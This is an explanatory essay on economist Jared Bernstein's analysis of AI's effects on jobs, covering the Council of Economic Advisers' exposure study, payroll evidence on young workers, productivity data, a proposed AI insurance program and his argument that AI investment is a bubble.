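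Most of this happened before generative AI, so it is better evidence of how earlier software affected clerical work. In its one test focused on the new technology, the Council compared each industry's job growth in 2023 with its trend from 2007 to 2019. Growth had slowed slightly more in industries with more exposed workers, but exposure explained very little of the variation. The Council acknowledged that substantial replacement of workers would probably have produced a stronger pattern, and thought most firms were still too early in adopting AI for such an effect to appear.

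The headline figure of 10 percent deserves less attention than it got, because the size of the vulnerable group comes largely from the choice of cut-offs. Exposure scores rise smoothly from one occupation to the next, so the 75th percentile is an arbitrary place to draw the line. That line produced a group with 20 percent of workers. Splitting the group at the workforce median for difficulty would leave 10 percent even if exposure and difficulty were unrelated. The Council's finding about who belonged to the vulnerable group held up better. When the Council moved the exposure line to the 50th or 90th percentile, the lower middle of the pay scale was still the most exposed.

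The Council said it was not forecasting total employment, because a list of today's tasks cannot predict what new tasks people will do. For total employment it relied on history, as Bernstein did. It did not forecast timing either, and it wrote that its predictions "may well be proven wrong."

### Help for displaced workers

The Council sought to identify vulnerable workers in advance so that help could be directed to them. The chapter's most concrete suggestion was to revive and expand Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program that retrained workers who had lost their jobs to imports and that closed to new applicants in 2022. A study the Council cited found that displaced workers accepted into the program earned tens of thousands of dollars more over the following years, though the benefit of the training may have faded. The Council also favored flexible unemployment insurance, and apprenticeships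 that teach skills workers can take to another employer. It discussed a special tax on AI without endorsing one, and noted research finding that taxing AI more heavily than other capital can help in the short run but not in the long run.

A government that wanted to help billing clerks would have struggled to find them, because the best federal records on workers do not include their occupations, and unemployment offices have trouble collecting occupations in a standard form. Bernstein's older remedy, full employment, does not depend on such records, and the Council noted that losing a job does far more damage in a weak economy.

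### The evidence on young workers since 2025

The Council's figures suggested that AI threatened older workers more than younger ones. Exposure was lowest among workers under 25, and the vulnerable share rose with age. The Council thought young people also had the most time to change course, while older workers might not find retraining worthwhile.

So far the clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same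 calculation, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. (The 13 percent in the study's first version came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to particular firms.) Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

These comparisons don't prove that AI is the cause. The more and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The usual alternative explanation is rising interest rates, but in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same authors argued that rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The evidence that AI is at least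 part of the cause is fairly good.

This evidence undermines the Council's inference about who would suffer, though not its finding on how many young people hold exposed jobs. The Council gave everyone in an occupation the same score, so a programmer in her first month counted the same as one with twenty years' experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this difference is the important one, because AI may replace the codified knowledge that people learn in school while complementing the tacit knowledge that they gain from experience. The gap also shrinks when they control for how educated an occupation's workers are, so some of the damage may be in the graduate jobs that the Council thought relatively safe. Difficulty has not been much of a barrier in software either. They note that AI's score on software-engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent in one year.

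The Council cited an earlier study, also by Brynjolfsson, in which AI raised the productivity of call-center workers, most of all the newest and least skilled. The Council took this as a hopeful sign that AI might help people who were not yet experts. But employers may hire fewer beginners if each one gets more done.

The Council was right to insist that exposure alone would not show which workers would lose out, and that it mattered whether AI substituted for workers or complemented them. In the payroll data, the declines are in occupations where people mainly use AI as a substitute, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as a complement.

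Young people's employment has fallen mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US describes the same pattern. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. Any such figure also depends on the old trend having been sustainable.

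The policies the Council had in mind would have difficulty addressing this problem. The Council sampled only people already in full-time, year-round work, and most of its remedies were for people who lose a job. A graduate who never gets a first job generally can't claim unemployment insurance and has no occupation to be displaced from.

The most recent news is a little better. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led a rise in openings in October, though the hiring rate held steady. Openings are weaker evidence than hires, because AI may make it easier for employers to post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. The Council may still prove right about office clerks and drivers. A September projection in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 70 percent of declining employment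 in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transportation.

Under President Trump, the Council returned to the subject in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2026 report. It called the evidence on employment "a mixed picture" and, like Bernstein's Council, relied on the record of past technologies. It also argued, much as Bernstein had in 2014, that cheaper products can raise demand enough to increase employment. It acknowledged that AI might be an exception if it came to work as independently as people do.

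## His writing on AI after leaving office in January 2025

Bernstein was writing a newsletter within weeks of leaving the White House, and by the autumn he was a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. His first comments on AI as a private economist were cautious. In a February interview for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank whose advisory board he had co-founded, he called AI "the thing that we say most about but know least about". In EIG's *Post-Bidenomics and what comes next* (2025), he hoped that AI would complement workers more than it replaced them. He saw a little evidence for this, but distrusted his hope because he wanted it to be true. In August, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their payroll evidence, Bernstein used the words "AI Whacking Young Workers" in the title of a newsletter post.

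### Why Americans fear AI more

Bernstein's fullest statement on AI is *AI and Jobs*, a newsletter post he had published by late May 2026. He starts with the puzzle of why Americans were much more negative about AI than people in other rich countries. A recent poll had found AI less popular in the United States than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Fear of being replaced can't explain the difference on its own, because people everywhere dislike a technology that might replace them.

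Bernstein mainly attributed Americans' fear of AI to low trust in government. In a post that The National Memo reprinted as *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI*, he quoted a Stanford study in which only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest share of any country surveyed, and the average was 54 percent.

He gave several reasons. Share prices go up when American chief executives talk about layoffs, and AI companies spend heavily on political influence. Many families already struggle to pay their bills, which makes the thought of losing a paycheck worse. He also thought nobody could rely on the Trump administration for protection. The main reason was that American workers "operate without a net". He argued that people take more entrepreneurial risks when they expect social policy to support them if they fail, and that they similarly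 worry less about a new technology if the government will cover most of their losses.

The trust figures give little support to the argument about safety nets, though. The most trusting countries he listed were Singapore, at 81 percent, and Indonesia, at 76 percent, and neither has a large welfare state. A better test would compare countries with similar trust in government but different benefits for the unemployed.

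### Demand, coal and software engineers

Bernstein sided with economists against the technology executives who were predicting that AI would cause double-digit unemployment. He wrote that there were so far "only weak correlations at best" between the use of AI at work and weak hiring or high unemployment. Looking for these correlations is a better test than national productivity because it measures harm where employers use AI, but it can miss effects on small groups. SIEPR, his own institute, thought AI might be part of the reason that unemployment among new graduates had reached 5.6 percent in early 2026.

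Bernstein attributed the weak correlations to demand, as he had in 2014. This time he added the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century British economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal because new steam engines needed only half as much for the same power. Similarly, AI lets a software engineer do more, and Bernstein quoted columnist Ezra Klein's observation that demand for engineers was booming.

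The paradox depends on how strongly demand responds. If an engine needs half the coal, total coal use rises only if people want more than twice as much power. If AI halves the hours it takes to write a program, engineers' total hours rise only if customers want more than twice as much software. The analogy also has a problem, because those engines still ran only on coal however efficient they became, while software needs engineers only as long as AI can't do the whole job. After that, a boom in demand for software would increase demand for AI rather than for engineers.

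Bernstein didn't claim certainty. "This time might be different," he wrote, and "surely many workers will be displaced."

### Productivity after the slowdown

*AI and Jobs* keeps the older, more general claim that productivity and jobs can grow together, but it doesn't repeat the productivity argument of the 2010s, which depended on slow productivity growth. By early 2026, Bernstein was treating faster productivity growth as a fact. In a column reprinted in The National Memo's *Mainstream Media Still Doesn't Know What To Do With Trump's Big Lies*, he called it by far the most potentially consequential macroeconomic development of the past few years. He wrote that if it lasted, the economy could grow faster without raising inflation, though there was "no guarantee" that working-class people would benefit.

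It isn't clear that AI caused the speed-up. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson saw AI's effect in the 2025 figures, while Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, joked that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The timing favors Slok's view, since productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to EIG, and the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

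Bernstein had suggested another possible cause in his EIG interview. When workers are scarce and wages are rising, firms that want to protect their profits have to find efficiencies they had been ignoring. That would fit the tight labor market of 2022. He said the effect was very hard to measure and, again, that he wanted it to be true.

A footnote to *AI and Jobs* complicates his use of the data. The text defines productivity as output per hour, but the footnote says he is thinking of total factor productivity, which is the output left unexplained after counting hours, capital and other inputs. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two are related like this:

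growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

The choice between output per hour and total factor productivity as a measure matters a lot at the moment. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck reports that output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while total factor productivity grew by 0.07 percent, on a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

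AI could displace workers without any technological acceleration as the footnote defines it, so Bernstein would be wrong to revive his old argument that the lack of acceleration is evidence against displacement. If capital's share of income is 40 percent and firms increase their capital per hour by 5 percent, output per hour rises by 2 percent even with no growth in total factor productivity. A company that laid off clerks and replaced them with servers costing nearly as much would produce this pattern.

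### An insurance program for AI

Bernstein urged Democrats to offer a "robust AI insurance program" in case the optimists were wrong. He wanted stronger unemployment insurance and more education and training that helps people work with AI. He also suggested looking at wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. If displacement proved extensive and lasting, he would consider job guarantees, in which the government employs people directly.

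A job guarantee is much more specific than his 2024 promise to "vaccinate" workers. It could also help the graduates whom the Council's remedies missed, since nobody needs a previous job to take a public one. Bernstein had also raised the idea in a December 2025 interview on The Chuck ToddCast, *Interview Only w/ Jared Bernstein*, where, according to the show notes, he thought it would work far better than a universal basic income. In *AI and Jobs*, his reason was that people want "the dignity of a job" and careers for their children.

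Unions are missing from the list, which is odd because the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had published his work on expanding collective bargaining only that March.

A job guarantee also needs jobs that AI can't do better than people. Bernstein named health care, child care and other personal services, along with music and literature, and said the AI-written books he had seen were bad. Child care is more likely than literature to remain such a job. In the mid-2010s he had listed statistical analysis as a skill that would complement machines, and in October 2026 he defended the analysts at his old office.

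Jason Furman, who chaired the Council under President Obama, had said that given a choice between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI. In a reply reported by Irwin (2026) in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, Bernstein wrote that the Council's work is "highly bespoke", because a president wants to know how a jobs report fits his agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. He added that it also takes skill at reading a room. He said he was far from an expert, but his sense was that AI "sucks at that and probably always will".

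In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) accepted much of this but kept his conclusion. He agreed that meetings, briefings and testimony fill most of a chair's day and that AI can't do them. But junior staff mostly analyze data and write, and he thought AI could do 95 percent of what he had done as a junior staffer under President Clinton. He also thought about ten people with AI could now do most of the work of the Council's 35 people. Bernstein's reply defends his own former job well but is less convincing about the jobs of his junior economists, some of whom stayed until eleven at night helping to turn new data into memos.

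The better evidence for his side came from Casey Mulligan, who served on the Council in President Trump's first term. Mulligan had built AI tools at two federal offices and said, according to Irwin's report, that the offices then needed more economists because demand for their research rose. This is a small-scale example of the Jevons paradox, but one person's experience can't show how common it is.

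### The case for a bubble

In October 2025 Bernstein had raised a different worry, that AI would earn too little. In *Warning*, a *New York Times* article, Bernstein and Cummings (2025) argued that AI investment was more likely than not a bubble, which they defined as investment in an asset that becomes persistently detached from the profit the asset could plausibly generate. Ryan Cummings, by then chief of staff at SIEPR, had been an economist at the Council.

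OpenAI said it needed at least $1 trillion for data centers and expected revenue of $13 billion that year. The authors estimated that AI investment's share of the economy was nearly a third larger than internet investment's had been during the dot-com boom. The S&P 500 had risen by nearly two-thirds since the release of ChatGPT, and seven firms that had invested heavily in AI accounted for more than half of the rise. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia cost about 55 times its annual earnings per share.

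One objection was that these seven firms, unlike many dot-com companies, made enormous profits. In a newsletter post published with the article, Bernstein answered that, except at Nvidia, almost none of the growth in those profits came from AI. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta earned their money from advertising, cloud services and shopping, and planned $335 billion of capital investment that year, much of it for AI.

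Bernstein was wrong to write that AI had contributed 13 percentage points to 157 percent growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that Azure had grown by 31 percent, with 13 points from AI, and that its AI services had grown by 157 percent. AI therefore supplied about two-fifths of Azure's growth. The broader mismatch between AI revenue and spending doesn't depend on this example. In Hendrix's *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (2025), Cummings put the four firms' AI revenue at $15 to $20 billion, against about $400 billion of spending, including research.

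### Profits that arrive later

The obvious reply is that revolutionary technologies take time to pay. Bernstein and Cummings conceded that if AI delivered over the next five to ten years, profits could justify the investment. Cummings' answer to Hendrix was that investors should pay less for money that arrives later. The value today of a future payoff is

present value = payoff / (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly return available elsewhere and t is the number of years. At 5 percent, $100,000 is worth about $61,000 if it comes in ten years and $8,700 if it comes in fifty.

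So the investors' case would still hold after a delay of five or ten years, but not after one of several decades. Investors also have to own the right companies. People who bet on the internet in 1999 were right about the technology, but many bought shares in firms like pets.com, which went bankrupt within nine months of going public.

Bernstein cited research by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, who found that heavy investment in an uncertain technology can be rational because anyone who waits for proof may miss most of the gains. If so, buying shares at high prices may be a reasonable gamble even if the prices later collapse. This weakens the claim that investors are ignoring profits, but it doesn't reduce the risk to everyone else.

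Later events somewhat support the optimists. By November 2025 OpenAI was heading toward $20 billion in revenue, according to Cummings. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, which leaves much room for sales to grow. But data-center investment had also climbed sharply, so higher revenue doesn't by itself show that the gap is closing. Share prices had not collapsed in the first months after the warning. The S&P 500 was up 17 percent over the year in January 2026, when Bernstein noted in The National Memo that worries about a bubble persisted.

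### From share prices to jobs

The danger to workers runs through the wealth effect, the tendency of people to spend more when their shares go up and less when they go down. Bernstein used an estimate of 2.8 cents of spending for each dollar of stock-market wealth. If the seven firms, then worth $20.4 trillion, lost a third of their value, consumers would spend about $190 billion less:

$20.4 trillion × 1/3 × 0.028 ≈ $190 billion

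That is a little over 0.6 percent of GDP, before counting any fall in data-center construction. Spending had become unusually dependent on shareholders. Over two years, it had grown by 17 percent among the wealthiest households and not at all in the middle class, although Bernstein warned that these figures were partly imputed.

Bernstein told NPR, in an interview included in Connecticut Public's *Is the AI boom an AI bubble?*, that the bursting of an AI bubble could cause a recession. Unemployment rose by a couple of percentage points after the dot-com crash and by more than five after the housing crash. Bernstein and Cummings expected a milder downturn than in 2008, because AI debt was less connected to the financial system and lenders were already charging risky borrowers high rates. Bivens, at the Economic Policy Institute, also saw little financial fragility that would affect the whole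 economy, and he thought the wealth effect was supporting spending more than AI investment was.

Bernstein separates the worry that AI will disappoint from the worry that it will take people's jobs by distinguishing the financing from the technology. He told NPR that AI's economic impact "could be huge", and pointed to the railroads, which ruined many investors and then transformed the economy. In the newsletter post, he and Cummings said explicitly that they weren't saying much about jobs.

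The worries also reinforce each other. The show notes for The Chuck ToddCast include the point that technology displaces the most workers during downturns, which is the closest Bernstein has come to connecting them. His arithmetic from 2014, in which growth in hours equals output growth minus productivity growth, shows why a downturn would be dangerous now. In January 2026 he expected output to grow by about 2.5 percent, and with productivity growing at 2.2 percent, that leaves 0.3 percent for hours. Subtracting 0.6 points of output for the wealth effect turns that growth into a 0.3 percent decline. The calculation is rough, because the output figure covers the whole economy and the productivity figure may not, but it shows how little demand has to fall before employers need fewer hours.

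Investors and workers could both lose at once. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition may push its price down so far that none of them earns back its investment, while employers use the cheap AI to replace staff. Bernstein hasn't worked through that case, but the stronger unemployment insurance he recommended against both dangers would help there too, though it might be harder to pay for. In June 2026 he and Bobby Kogan published a report on the national debt for the Center for American Progress, whose title included the words "we should not count on AI to fix the problem".
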